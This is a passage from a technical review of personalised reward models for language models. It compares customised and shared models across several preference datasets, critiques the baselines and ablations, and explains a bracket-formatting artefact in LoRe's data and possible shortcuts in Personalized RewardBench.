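Without the shared model as a baseline, we would see only that the 8B version of P-GenRM gains 16 points on Chatbot Arena and 13 on PRISM over an untrained judge. The shared model accounts for 11 of those points in each case, which leaves about 5 on Chatbot Arena and 2 on PRISM. In every column, VPL, PAL and GPO (a method that predicts a group's preferences from a few examples) beat the untrained judge but lose to the shared model.

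SynthesizeMe compares the most closely matched customised and shared models. Both are trained reward models, and the main difference is the persona in the input. The customised model's gains over the shared one are 2.6, 0.9, −0.4 and 0.3 points. All four are smaller than the combined standard errors, so this test doesn't establish that the personas help.

P-GenRM's lead is larger and appears in all four columns, but P-GenRM differs from the shared model in much more than its access to information about the user. It reads three of the user's past choices, writes a description of the user, derives weighted criteria for the current prompt and scores both responses. When one PRISM participant asked for music recommendations, the model gave helpfulness a weight of 30 and factual accuracy a weight of 20. When the same person asked about moral responsibility, it added a criterion for philosophical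 engagement.

P-GenRM first learned this procedure from examples written by OpenAI's o3 model. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for ranking pairs correctly and covering the user's stated or inferred preferences, and a final stage added harder pairs. The shared model outputs a score directly and had none of this training. Some of P-GenRM's lead could therefore come from written reasoning or o3's general judgement of quality. Without the reinforcement learning and the final stage, P-GenRM scores 66.8% on Chatbot Arena, slightly below the shared model, even though it still receives the user's history.

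Zhang and colleagues came close to running the experiment that would separate these explanations. They varied how many past choices P-GenRM saw on Chatbot Arena:

| Past choices per user | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.8% | 64.6% | 72.7% | 72.5% |

The rise suggests that P-GenRM uses the past choices, although it's odd that the third choice adds 8 points and the fourth adds none. With one or two choices, P-GenRM is less accurate than the shared model. The missing user-blind baseline would be a version trained the same way but with no past choices. If it scored about 60%, the past choices would explain most of P-GenRM's accuracy. If it scored 70%, most of P-GenRM's lead over the shared model would come from its training and written reasoning.

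A smaller experiment, on 15% of the PRISM data, did include a version in which o3 reasoned without any information about the user. It scored 62.4%. Adding demographic details raised this to 63.3%, and writing a persona first raised it to 64.0%. The best result, 66.2%, came from combining the persona with the user's stated style requirements and ratings of what mattered to them. User information therefore added at most 3.8 points in these tests.

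P-GenRM also has something close to an other-user baseline. Zhang and colleagues can average the model's scores over several runs, using either the user's own history or the histories of similar users.

| Histories used | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| 8 runs with the user's own | 73.6% | 65.8% |
| 4 runs with the user's own, 4 with similar users' | 73.7% | 66.2% |
| 8 runs with similar users' only | 66.9% | 57.7% |
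| 16 runs with the user's own, 8 with similar users' | 75.9% | 68.1% |

Replacing the user's own history entirely with similar users' histories lowers P-GenRM's accuracy by 7 points on Chatbot Arena and 8 on PRISM, so its predictions depend on whose history it is given. These drops don't measure the gain from customisation. On PRISM, accuracy with similar users' histories is almost 6 points below the shared model's, so at least part of the drop there comes from the wrong history making predictions worse.

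The best result, 75.9% in the last row, comes from 24 runs. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of it to similar users' preferences, but the first two rows use eight runs each and are almost identical. Averaging more runs could also help a judge with no information about the user, so the fair comparison is a version of P-GenRM without that information that also gets 24 runs.

Another result also favours customisation. Zhang and colleagues sorted PRISM's users into groups with similar inferred preferences and averaged accuracy over groups, so that small groups counted as much as large ones. The 8B version of P-GenRM scored 65.2% and the 70B shared model 60.6%, a gap of 4.6 points, compared with only 1.9 points when accuracy is averaged over pairs. The shared model is apparently weaker on the smaller groups, where we would expect customisation to help most. However, the groups come from P-GenRM's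 own descriptions of users, and another way of grouping people might give a different gap.

### Customised models compared with one another

Seo and Lee report that P-Check predicts choices more accurately than existing customised reward models on three benchmarks. In P-Check, a small language model writes a checklist from the current prompt and a summary of the user's history. An untrained judge scores each response from 1 to 10 on every item, and the reward is a weighted sum of these scores. None of the test users appear in the training data.

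The fine-tuned models in their main results (GPO, VPL, PAL and a Bradley-Terry model with SynthesizeMe) all receive information about the user, so a method that beats them might not beat a shared model, which receives none. VPL scores 58.2% on PRISM in Seo and Lee's test with an 8B model, but the shared 8B model in Zhang and colleagues' test of PRISM scored 63.3%. A new method could therefore beat VPL by 4 points and still do worse than the shared model.

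The two papers also give a rough idea of how much training on a dataset improves accuracy on it. Both tested an 8B reward model with SynthesizeMe. On PRISM, Seo and Lee measured an accuracy of 62.7%, and Zhang and colleagues measured 62.8%. On Chatbot Arena, they measured 56.4% and 69.8%, respectively. Seo and Lee trained on PRISM and treated Chatbot Arena as a new dataset, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained on data from both. Other details of the two tests may differ, but the 13-point gap on Chatbot Arena is about five times SynthesizeMe's gain over the shared model on that dataset.

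P-Check's judge is untrained, so training on the dataset can only help through the checklist. An improvement over the same judge without a checklist therefore has two possible explanations: the checklist describes what this user wants, or it describes a good answer to the prompt, which would help with any user. Seo and Lee raise the second possibility. People reject responses because of factual errors as well as taste, so a checklist derived from their choices can end up testing general quality.

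To fix this, they have a language model write responses for other users with very different preferences. An item gets more weight if it helps to separate the user's chosen response from the ones written for those other users. For example, "gives correct dates" would get little weight if all the responses had correct dates, while "avoids personal advice" might get a lot.

In a preliminary experiment, Seo and Lee gave four language models the histories of 100 users and asked which of two responses the user preferred. The models were right 52% to 57% of the time. Adding a checklist based on the user's known choices between other responses to the same prompt raised this to between 81% and 87%, while a persona based on known choices raised it only to between 66% and 69%. But when the models had to pick the user's checklist from two candidates, they were right 50% to 53% of the time. A good checklist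 therefore helped the models a lot, but they could hardly tell from a user's history which checklist was the user's.

The 81% to 87% result doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from tailoring the checklist to the user, since people who judge the same prompt may share many of the same criteria. Giving the judge a checklist written for the same prompt but a different user would test this. If accuracy barely fell, the user's own checklist would mostly be describing good answers in general.

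### A shared model with the same data

Lee and colleagues compare VRF with a non-personalised Bradley-Terry model and with VPL, PAL, LoRe and PReF. They report that VRF beats all of them on PersonalLLM, Reddit TL;DR and PRISM, for both seen and unseen users. The non-personalised model is the right baseline for the claim that VRF improves on a shared model. Each result is an average over five runs with different starting values and data splits, so one lucky run is a less likely explanation for the improvement.

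Two differences between the models remain. First, VRF splits each user's pairs into a reference set, which the encoder uses to infer the user's preferences, and a target set, on which the model learns to predict choices. Lee and colleagues define the shared model's loss over the target sets only. If they trained it that way, VRF had access to pairs that the shared model didn't. Adding the reference pairs to the shared model's training data would remove this advantage.

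Second, VRF has several reward functions and a different training loss. Suppose two functions have equal weight for a user. One favours the response that the user chose by 3 points, and the other favours the rejected response by 1. The average difference μ is 1 and the variance σ² is 4. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model would turn a difference of 1 into a probability of 73%. VRF instead uses

P = sigmoid(μ / √(1 + πσ²/8)),

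which gives 65%, because the two functions disagree. For a user with all the weight on the first function, the variance is zero and the formula is the usual one.

Dividing μ by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so this adjustment can't change which response ranks higher once the model is trained. It can raise accuracy only by reducing the influence of uncertain estimates during training. That might help even if every user had the same weights, so VRF could beat the ordinary shared model partly because it has a better loss or more reward functions.

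Retraining VRF with the reference pairs shuffled across users would test both possibilities, because the loss and the number of reward functions would stay the same. Any accuracy VRF lost would be the part that depends on having the user's own reference pairs.

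## Do customised reward models beat a shared one when both are tested?

Several teams have compared customised reward models with a shared one on the same held-out pairs. The customised models are much more accurate when users hold opposite preferences. On ordinary human preference data, the gains are usually a few points, and in some tests there are none.

### Users with opposite preferences

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on P-SOUPS, PersonalLLM and Reddit TL;DR. Two of the eight, the off-the-shelf model and the shared one, use no information about the user. The table gives accuracies for their largest training sets (50,000 samples for P-SOUPS, 100,000 for PersonalLLM and 35,000 for Reddit TL;DR).

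| Model | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | Reddit TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| Shared | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| User label in front of the prompt | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| Language model shown three past choices | 48% | 51% | 49% |
| VPL | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| GPO | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| Separate model per user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| User embeddings | 86% | 88% | 68% |

The user-embedding model beats the shared model by 37 points on P-SOUPS, 14 on PersonalLLM and 4 on Reddit TL;DR. Two figures that Dong and colleagues highlight do not compare customised models with a shared one. Their "up to 6%" improvement is over separate models for each user, so it shows the benefit of pooling users' data. Their 36% difference between methods seems to be the gap on P-SOUPS between user embeddings (86%) and user labels (50%), both forms of customisation.

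Customised reward models gain more over the shared model in datasets where users disagree on more of the pairs. At least some users disagree on 100% of pairs in P-SOUPS, 87% in PersonalLLM and 49% in Reddit TL;DR. On Reddit TL;DR, the off-the-shelf model is slightly better than the shared one, so customised models lead the best user-blind model by 3 points.

On PersonalLLM, the three users for whom the shared model is least accurate get most of the gain from user embeddings. Their accuracy rises by 22, 30 and 22 points, while the other five users gain between 0 and 10. Accuracy for User 8, who usually disagrees with the majority, rises from 35% to 57%, but a separate model reaches 71%. The user-embedding model shares most of its parameters between users, so its predictions for User 8 may be skewed towards the other seven users' preferences.

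A model given user information may not use it. VPL's accuracy matches the shared model's to two decimal places for each of the eight PersonalLLM users. We would expect this if VPL had learned to ignore its user variable, the failure that Kim and Kim describe. Putting a user label in front of the prompt was no better. It scored below the shared model on two datasets and one point above it on the third.

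The best design also depends on the amount of training data. On P-SOUPS, separate models are more accurate than user embeddings with 1,000 training samples (74% vs. 55%) but less accurate with 10,000 (79% vs. 83%). On Reddit TL;DR with 1,000 samples, the shared model is more accurate than user embeddings (59% vs. 57%).

A method that has learned how to adapt to new users can need much less data from each one. On PersonalLLM, GPO reached 83% accuracy with only 30 pairs from each new user, compared with 74% for the shared model. Using the model of the most similar existing user gave 73%, and briefly training the shared model on the new user's 30 pairs gave 71%.

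Rezk and colleagues also found large gains on a version of Reddit TL;DR in which users differ between two opposed styles. They trained on 10 users with about 2,100 pairs each and tested on 31 unseen users with 100 pairs each. PAL scored 87.0% and LoRe 82.6%, against 73.7% for the shared model. Users like these are easy to fit because a few choices reveal which of the two styles they follow. A shared model applies one style to everyone, so it ranks the smaller group's pairs wrongly whenever the styles conflict.

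### Unseen users on PRISM and Pref-LaMP

Rezk and colleagues ran the same methods on two less artificial datasets. On PRISM, they trained on 1,232 users with about 22 pairs each and tested on 139 unseen users with about 15 each. They built the other dataset, Pref-LaMP, from researchers' abstracts and titles. The preferred response is the abstract's actual title, and the rejected one is the title of a paper with a similar abstract. Pref-LaMP has 485 training users and 126 unseen users, with about 49 pairs each.

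| Model | Reddit TL;DR, two styles | PRISM | Pref-LaMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 73.7% | 64.5% | 85.0% |
| PAL | 87.0% | 62.5% | 53.8% |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 56.5% | 65.6% |
| LoRe, alternating training | Not tested | 60.3% | 85.0% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 62.7% | 51.5% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.3% | 43.6% |
| Small separate network per user | 76.8% | 49.7% | 65.3% |
| The same, averaged version | 77.8% | 49.1% | 67.3% |

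The PRISM column covers all the test pairs from unseen users. The best customised model, PReF, scores 1.8 points below the shared one. The shared model also comes first in a smaller test with one pair per user. The separate networks score about 50%, perhaps because roughly 15 pairs are too few to train even a small network.

On Pref-LaMP, only the alternating version of LoRe, which updates the user weights and the shared part in turn instead of together, matches the shared model. One reason for the lack of gain may be that the task hardly requires knowledge of the author. If the prompt is the author's abstract, a model can get most pairs right by checking which title fits the abstract. A preference for puns or colons would matter only when both titles fit about equally well.

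The training must have gone wrong for the methods with the lowest scores on Pref-LaMP. VPL's 43.6% is worse than guessing, although a customised model could in principle match the shared one by ignoring the user. These scores are therefore little evidence of whether authors' styles differ. The fairest reading of the table is that these methods, as Rezk and colleagues trained them, are unreliable on sparse data.

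### Splitting the weights into a shared part and a personal part

Comparing whole models leaves open which part of a customised model produces its accuracy. Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), the method of Eldagla and colleagues, addresses this by writing each user's weights as

w_u = w̄ + δ_u,

where w̄ is the same for everyone and δ_u is user u's personal deviation. With V as the table of shared reward directions, V·w̄ gives the population's preferences and V·δ_u gives the user's departure from them. The training loss is

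average Bradley-Terry loss + λ_pop · ‖V·w̄‖² + λ_δ · average over users of ‖V·δ_u‖².

The symbol ‖·‖² means the sum of squared entries, so the last two terms penalise large preferences. Separate penalties let the researchers keep the personal parts small without shrinking the shared part. They used validation pairs to choose penalty strengths of 0.01 for the shared part and 10 for the personal parts. Ten was the largest value they tried, which suggests that the personal parts weren't helping on new pairs.

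Eldagla and colleagues fitted RBD to 200 English-speaking users of Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs each, using embeddings from a frozen 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. The Skywork model's off-the-shelf scores ranked 64.0% of held-out pairs correctly, and RBD scored 3.0 points higher. RBD's personal parts changed accuracy by −0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19, so the whole gain came from the shared direction.

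They checked several ways in which this result could be misleading:

- If the penalty had suppressed real differences between users, weakening it should have helped. Nine strengths from 0 to 16 made no measurable difference.
- If users had supplied too few pairs, the most active ones should have gained. Neither the 141 users with at least 200 pairs nor the 37 with at least 250 did.
- If the personal parts had contained useful information, a user's own direction should have beaten another user's. The difference was about zero on both Community Alignment and PRISM.

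RBD would look much better if it were compared only with LoRe. After correcting an error in LoRe's data preparation, the researchers measured LoRe at 3.2 points below the off-the-shelf model and 6.2 points below RBD. LoRe had memorised its training data, ranking 99.5% of the training pairs correctly but only 61% of the test pairs. RBD ranked 72.5% and 67% correctly. A reader who saw only this comparison might attribute RBD's lead to a better model of each user, when it came from less memorisation.

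Eldagla and colleagues also tested adaptation to new users. They fitted the shared part on 140 users, froze it, and learned only δ_u for each of the other 60.

| Pairs from each new user | Off-the-shelf | Shared part only | With a personal part | Change from the personal part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 points |
| 10 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 points |
| 25 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 points |
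| 50 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 points |

For new users, the shared part alone scores highest in every row, although its lead is small and varies between runs. It beats the off-the-shelf model by 2.9 points for people it wasn't trained on, nearly the same margin as for people it was trained on. In another test, the researchers split 941 users into halves and fitted a shared direction to each. The direction fitted to one half scored 67.0% on the other half's pairs, compared with 67.2% for the direction fitted to that other half. The shared part therefore generalises to other annotators of the same dataset.

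A direction fitted to PRISM applies less well to a different dataset. On Community Alignment, it scored 59.8%, below the off-the-shelf model's 63.6% on the same pairs. The gain over the off-the-shelf model seems to depend on the particular prompts, responses and annotators in the data used for fitting.

This result is harder to interpret because RBD's shared direction was trained alongside the personal parts, which may have made it better than a direction trained alone. The researchers also fitted a single direction without user terms, using ordinary logistic regression. On one split of Community Alignment, it scored 64.9%, while RBD's shared direction scored 70.5%. On PRISM, the figures were 57.6% and 63.3%. The gaps of almost 6 points could come from RBD's penalties and stopping rule, or partly from having personal terms during training. Training RBD with every δ_u fixed at zero from the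 start would show whether the personal terms contributed.

### Could RBD have found personal preferences?

RBD might have found no gain because it cannot detect personal preferences at all. Eldagla and colleagues tested this possibility with two positive controls, datasets they knew contained personal preferences.

The first control has 60 simulated users. Each likes some features of a response, such as a confident tone, and dislikes others. They judge responses from the same pool and supply 14,400 pairs, an average of 240 each. The researchers left out pairs on which a simulated user would be nearly indifferent, so the labels contain little noise. A shared direction scores 52% on these users, while a direction fitted to the individual user scores 91%. Over four runs, a user's own direction scored an average of 40 points higher than another user's, compared with a difference of about zero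 on the human datasets.

The second control uses real response embeddings from PRISM, with 15 pairs per user. The researchers picked a direction, removed any existing preference along it, and divided users into two groups. They shifted the difference between the chosen and rejected embeddings along that direction for one group and against it for the other. Accuracy was 54% with no shift and 83% with a shift half as long as a typical difference between two responses. Each user's own direction scored 88%, and a single direction for everyone scored 57%. Fifteen pairs per user are therefore enough to find a preference of this kind.

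However, the planted preference is very strong. Embeddings in this experiment have 4,096 entries, so a random direction typically accounts for about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, of the length of the difference between two embeddings. The smallest shift tested was 1/2, about 32 times as much. This is only a rough comparison, because real embeddings don't spread evenly in all directions. But increasing the shift eightfold left accuracy at 83%, which suggests that RBD could detect shifts much smaller than 1/2. Testing shifts between 0 and 1/2 would show how strong a personal preference has to be for RBD to detect it.

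### Gains over a shared model on human data

Some studies from 2026 do report gains on human choices. P-GenRM beat a shared model by about 2 points on PRISM and 5 on Chatbot Arena. Lee and colleagues report that VRF beat a shared model on PRISM and Reddit TL;DR. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on Reddit TL;DR and Chatbot Arena with a method that also learns from responses nobody has judged.

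PerSPL trains a customised model of the same form as LoRe on each user's labelled pairs. The model then scores single responses from a large common pool and predicts whether that user would have chosen each one. PerSPL adds the confident predictions to the training data, resets the model to random values, and repeats the process. The same response can be labelled as liked for one user and disliked for another.

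This requires scores that are comparable across prompts, which the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't provide. Suppose a model scores two responses to one prompt 101 and 100, and two responses to another prompt 1 and 0. It ranks both pairs correctly, but the rejected response to the first prompt scores 99 points above the preferred response to the second. PerSPL therefore adds a penalty that pushes the average score of each pair towards zero. Centring both pairs would change their scores to 0.5 and −0.5, so a single threshold could separate liked from disliked responses.

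Xu and colleagues used 20 seen and 20 unseen annotators from Reddit TL;DR, with 100 labelled pairs for each seen annotator and 50 for each unseen one. They also used 19 seen and 19 unseen users from Chatbot Arena, with 25 pairs for each seen user and 12 for each unseen one. MRM learns starting weights that a few training steps can fit to any user. The ± figures are standard deviations over five runs.

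| Model | Arena, seen | Arena, unseen | TL;DR, seen | TL;DR, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf | 80.3 ± 1.4 | 76.9 ± 1.4 | 64.5 ± 0.8 | 64.6 ± 0.8 |
| Shared | 80.3 ± 2.0 | 78.1 ± 3.0 | 63.2 ± 4.8 | 64.3 ± 3.8 |
| LoRe | 81.3 ± 2.1 | 78.4 ± 2.1 | 65.3 ± 1.5 | 68.4 ± 0.4 |
| MRM | 80.7 ± 1.4 | 77.2 ± 1.6 | 70.0 ± 1.0 | 69.8 ± 0.6 |
| PerSPL | 83.0 ± 3.0 | 81.0 ± 2.4 | 70.7 ± 1.2 | 70.1 ± 0.6 |

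On Reddit TL;DR, PerSPL beats the shared model by 7.5 points for seen users and 5.8 for unseen ones. On Chatbot Arena, its gains are 2.7 and 2.9 points. MRM's gains on Reddit TL;DR are nearly as large as PerSPL's, so the result there doesn't depend on one method. PerSPL's gain for seen users was 6.5 points when each had 150 labelled pairs instead of 100.

Unjudged responses explain only a small part of the gain on Reddit TL;DR. PerSPL scored 69.5% for seen users when trained on the labelled pairs alone, without the centring penalty. That is 6.3 points above the shared model, which used the same pairs and frozen embeddings.

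Those 6.3 points may not all come from customisation, because the shared baseline is weak. It scores below the off-the-shelf model on Reddit TL;DR, and its accuracy varies by almost 5 points between runs. LoRe uses the same kind of scoring layer, embeddings and labels as the labelled-only version of PerSPL but is trained differently, and it scores 4.2 points lower for seen users. A different training procedure might improve the shared model by as much. Retraining PerSPL with the same weights for every user would provide the missing baseline.

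On Chatbot Arena the shared model is at least as accurate as the off-the-shelf one, so it is a more convincing baseline. But PerSPL also used unjudged responses from 3,166 comparisons there, and the shared model did not. A shared model could learn from unjudged responses too, by guessing what people in general would choose. Without testing such a model, we can't tell how much of PerSPL's gain of almost 3 points comes from fitting individual users.

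### Disagreement and data per user

The next table lists the main comparisons. For the three tests by Dong and colleagues, the number of pairs per user is based on the assumption that the training sample count is a total for all users, so the real number could be higher. Some of the other counts include test pairs.

| Test | Source of preferences | Pairs per user | Shared | Best customised | Gain |
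|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS, Dong and colleagues | Simulated, opposed criteria | 8,300 or more | 49% | 86% | +37 |
| PersonalLLM, Dong and colleagues | Simulated | 12,500 or more | 74% | 88% | +14 |
| Reddit TL;DR, Rezk and colleagues | Two opposed styles | 100 | 73.7% | 87.0% | +13.3 |
| Reddit TL;DR, Xu and colleagues | Human | 100 | 63.2% | 70.7% | +7.5 |
| Reddit TL;DR, Dong and colleagues | Human | 7,000 or more | 64% | 68% | +4 |
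| Chatbot Arena, Xu and colleagues | Human | 25 | 80.3% | 83.0% | +2.7 |
| Pref-LaMP, Rezk and colleagues | Authors' own titles | 49 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 |
| Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues | Human | 225 | 67% | 67% | −0.07 |
| PRISM, Rezk and colleagues | Human | 15 | 64.5% | 62.7% | −1.8 |

Several of these tests included many customised models. Picking the best one after seeing the test results makes customisation look slightly better than it would on new pairs, so the null results are a little stronger than they appear.

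Disagreement between users explains the largest gains in the table. The top three all come from datasets whose users differ in a simple, systematic way. Xu and colleagues' PersonalLLM results show the same effect within one dataset. The shared model scored 88.9% when the simulated users were fairly similar and 81.7% when they differed most, which left more room for customisation.

The number of pairs per user also matters, but it doesn't explain the pattern by itself. GPO needed 30 pairs to fit a new PersonalLLM user, and RBD found the preference planted in PRISM with 15. These users were easy to fit because their preferences were strong and their choices consistent. If a person mildly prefers short responses but often chooses on other grounds, a model might need hundreds of pairs to detect that preference. Even active human users often supply too few. Gârbacea and colleagues made separate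 rankings for active Chatbot Arena users, and 57% of these rankings were statistically indistinguishable from a random order.

Community Alignment is the hardest case to explain. Its users compared deliberately varied responses, and those in the RBD test supplied far more pairs than PRISM participants did. Either these users' disagreements are mostly noise, or their preferences differ in ways that RBD can't represent.

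### How far the null results extend

Rezk and colleagues used small models, with 135 million parameters for Reddit TL;DR and 500 million for the other two datasets. A small model may miss the features on which people disagree. But across studies, size seems to make little difference for shared models on PRISM. *PEBS* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter shared model on PRISM and measured 64.0% on people absent from the training data, about 3 points above a comparable model with 500 million parameters. Rezk and colleagues' shared model scored 64.5% with 500 million parameters, and RBD's shared direction scored 63.3% on embeddings from an 8-billion-parameter model. These tests used different splits, so the scores aren't exactly comparable. None of the tests shows how much a larger model would help the customised methods.

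The PRISM and Pref-LaMP results also depend on how well Rezk and colleagues reproduced other teams' methods. They rewrote PReF to score one response at a time. PReF normally gets its starting values from a table of many users' choices on the same pairs, but PRISM has almost no such overlap. For the alternating version of LoRe, they left out a term that keeps the model close to an existing reward model, since they weren't starting from one. Both changes are reasonable, but the original versions might have scored higher on suitable data.

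RBD is limited in a different way, because it adjusts only a linear scoring layer on top of frozen embeddings and so can learn only preferences that appear as directions in those embeddings. Suppose Ana wants short answers to factual questions and long answers to moral ones. RBD can learn this only if the embedding has a feature that combines answer length with question type. Retraining the whole network could create such a feature, given enough data. PerSPL and LoRe have the same limitation in these tests, so PerSPL's gains on Reddit TL;DR suggest that a linear layer is sometimes enough.

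The large gains on simulated users show that a method can learn consistent preferences of a known form, but human preferences may be weaker, noisier or more dependent on the prompt. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), which updates reward models at test time, includes a shared baseline but tests only on simulated users, so it can't show whether customisation helps people. Even the human data that Dong and colleagues used came from only five annotators, all summarising workers who had judged thousands of pairs.

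A null result in any of these tests doesn't show that people lack individual preferences. Eldagla and colleagues limit their conclusion to what RBD can recover from the embeddings and data they used. Asking Community Alignment's annotators the same questions again would help show whether their disagreements are noise or individual preferences that RBD missed.

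## How can a model score well without knowing the user?

A reward model can rank most held-out pairs correctly without having learned what any user prefers. The dataset may contain an artefact, a feature of its construction that reveals the preferred response. The preferred responses may be better in ways that nearly everyone values. The test responses may also have appeared in the model's training data. These factors usually raise the accuracy of a shared model trained on the same pairs as much as that of a customised one, so comparing the two often keeps their effect from being mistaken for a gain from customisation. But both accuracies are then poor evidence of how well the models have learned what people prefer.

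### Square brackets in LoRe's data

Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted preferences more accurately and generalised better to unseen users. Rezk and colleagues later noted that the released code did not reproduce the paper's results on PRISM. They attributed this to how the code prepares the dataset, and cited an issue report in LoRe's public repository.

Eldagla and colleagues describe the error in detail. The script stored each preferred response as plain text but each rejected response as a list with the text inside it. When the software assembled the model's input, it printed the list with its punctuation. A pair about vaccines would have looked like this:

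| | What the model received |
|---|---|
| Preferred response | Vaccines train your immune system to recognise a virus. |
| Rejected response | ['Vaccines contain a weakened form of the virus.'] |

A model can rank every such pair correctly by giving low scores to responses that contain square brackets. Holding out test pairs doesn't prevent this, because the same script formatted them. In 151 of 12,999 conversation turns, the list was empty, so the rejected "response" was just a pair of brackets.

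After Eldagla and colleagues formatted both sides as plain text and dropped the empty cases, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, level with the off-the-shelf model's 59.0% on PRISM. They report that Bose and colleagues confirmed in private correspondence that the error had affected the published accuracies.

On the faulty data, all of LoRe's shared reward directions converged on the one that detects brackets. Each user's weights add up to one, so any weighted mix of these identical directions is the same direction. LoRe therefore scored responses almost identically for every user, and the brackets made those scores 98% accurate.

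An accuracy of 98% on human choices should itself raise suspicion. The noise-ceiling formula implies that a model can reach 98% only if people repeat at least 96% of their choices when asked again, and the one direct measurement described earlier found that they repeated 68%.

The error is in the data, not in LoRe's formula. When Rezk and colleagues wrote their own version of LoRe, it beat a shared model on Reddit TL;DR. But anyone who reuses the released script will get the same brackets, and Eldagla and colleagues had to discard their first set of PRISM embeddings for this reason.

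### Better answers in Personalized RewardBench

A model can score well without knowing the user, even when the data contain no formatting errors, if the preferred responses are better by general standards. Personalized RewardBench, which Ma and colleagues published in April 2026, is a useful case because they tested for several shortcuts themselves.

The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different person. They come from LaMP-QA, a dataset that lists what each person wanted the answer to cover, with about five criteria per question. In one example, somebody asks about a problem at work, and one criterion is "Communication with Supervisor".

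Gemini-3-Flash wrote both responses in every pair. For the preferred response, it received the question, the user's profile (up to ten related posts from their history) and the criteria. For the rejected response, it received instructions to avoid the criteria. In the example, the preferred response encourages a structured conversation with the supervisor, while the rejected one discusses only the technical side of the problem.

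Five annotators then rated the responses from 1 to 5 on three aspects of general quality and on the personal criteria. When they found fault with a response, Gemini used their comments to rewrite it. This happened in 156 pairs in the first round and 26 in the second.

| | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle and personal development | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 767 | 989 | 1,074 |
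| Factuality, preferred / rejected | 4.94 / 4.55 | 4.96 / 4.66 | 4.99 / 4.72 |
| Relevance, preferred / rejected | 4.99 / 4.53 | 4.97 / 4.63 | 4.98 / 4.50 |
| Helpfulness, preferred / rejected | 4.89 / 4.39 | 4.95 / 4.55 | 4.97 / 4.30 |
| Personal criteria, preferred / rejected | 4.84 / 1.46 | 4.88 / 1.44 | 4.93 / 1.49 |
| Accuracy of two style-only classifiers | 62%, 65% | 63%, 65% | 61%, 65% |
| Best user-blind reward model (Gemini-3-Flash) | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
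| Oracle (Gemini-3-Flash shown the criteria) | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the two responses differ mainly in how well they meet the personal criteria. The ratings support this, since the gap is about 3.4 points on the personal criteria and only 0.27 to 0.67 on general quality. A user-blind model has no access to the personal criteria, but it can still score well from a small difference in general quality if that difference usually favours the same side of the pair.

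The average helpfulness scores allow a rough estimate of the accuracy a model could reach by judging helpfulness alone. In society and culture, rejected responses average 0.70 points below the maximum of 5, while nearly all preferred responses get a 5. If raters used whole numbers, this gap could mean that 70% of rejected responses lost one point, or that 17.5% lost four. A judge who picked the more helpful response and guessed on ties would be right about 85% of the time in the first case and 59% in the second. Gemini's 75.5% falls within this range, so general quality could explain all of its lead over chance.

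The difference in general quality may be smaller than the ratings suggest, though. The annotators could see the criteria, and someone who knows that the asker wanted advice about a supervisor may well rate an answer without it as less helpful.

#### The authors' explanation

According to Ma and colleagues, models that know nothing about the user score above 50% because personal criteria partly overlap with what most people value, such as clear structure and practical advice. For instance, talking to one's supervisor is sensible in most disputes at work. They argue that the gap of more than 20 points between the best user-blind model and the oracle reflects truly personal preferences.

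The overlap is plausible and fits the helpfulness ratings. But the size of the gap depends on how good today's user-blind models are. A better general reward model could narrow the gap, as later user-blind models raised the best accuracy on PPE's human votes.

The oracle also has an easier task than a customised model. It is given the criteria Gemini used to make the two responses differ, so its 98–99% accuracy shows that the pairs follow those criteria. A customised model has to infer the criteria from the user's earlier posts, which may not contain enough information. No one has measured the highest accuracy a model could reach from those posts.

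To find out how personal the criteria are, researchers could show each pair to several other people with the same problem. If most of them chose the response the user preferred, the pair would mainly test general quality.

#### Tests for style and wording

Ma and colleagues trained two simple classifiers to tell preferred responses from rejected ones by style. One used the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of". The other used response length, sentence length, number of sentences, punctuation and variety of vocabulary. The classifiers were right 61% to 65% of the time, which Ma and colleagues take as evidence that style cannot reliably identify the preferred response.

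Those figures may understate how useful the cue is, because the classifiers appear to have labelled one response at a time, and comparing two responses is easier. If a classifier's scores for preferred and rejected responses are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, an accuracy of 61–65% on single responses corresponds to 66–71% on pairs. For comparison, 16 of the 17 off-the-shelf reward models in the benchmark average 71% or less across the three domains.

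This doesn't show that the reward models rely on style, since the classifiers had trained on the benchmark's own responses and the reward models had not. In the more relevant paraphrase test, Ma and colleagues had a language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, rewrite every response with different words and sentence structures but the same meaning. Across six scalar reward models, accuracy changed by between −2.1 and +0.8 points, which is within the margin of error. If the models had relied on particular phrases, accuracy should have dropped further.

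In the paraphrase test, the 8B Skywork model's accuracy on the original responses is 62.0%, but its average in the main results is 68.5%. The two tests must have differed in some way that the paper doesn't explain.

More importantly, an answer with better advice still has better advice after paraphrasing, so the test can rule out that a model relies on wording but not that it relies on general quality.

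#### Accuracy with and without the profile

Ma and colleagues found that inserting raw user profiles into the input of off-the-shelf reward models lowered accuracy, even though profiles should help if the benchmark mainly tests knowledge of the user. They suggest these models never learned to use profiles. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above its original level, when a separately trained model first turned the profile into a list of likely criteria.

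Five kinds of customised reward model were trained on Chatbot Arena data, with and without a short persona derived from the user's history. The persona raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons when the reward models were built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but lowered it in 10 of 15 when they were built on a 3-billion-parameter one. For example, the Bradley-Terry model built on the smaller Llama scored 71.2% on lifestyle questions without the persona and 68.6% with it.

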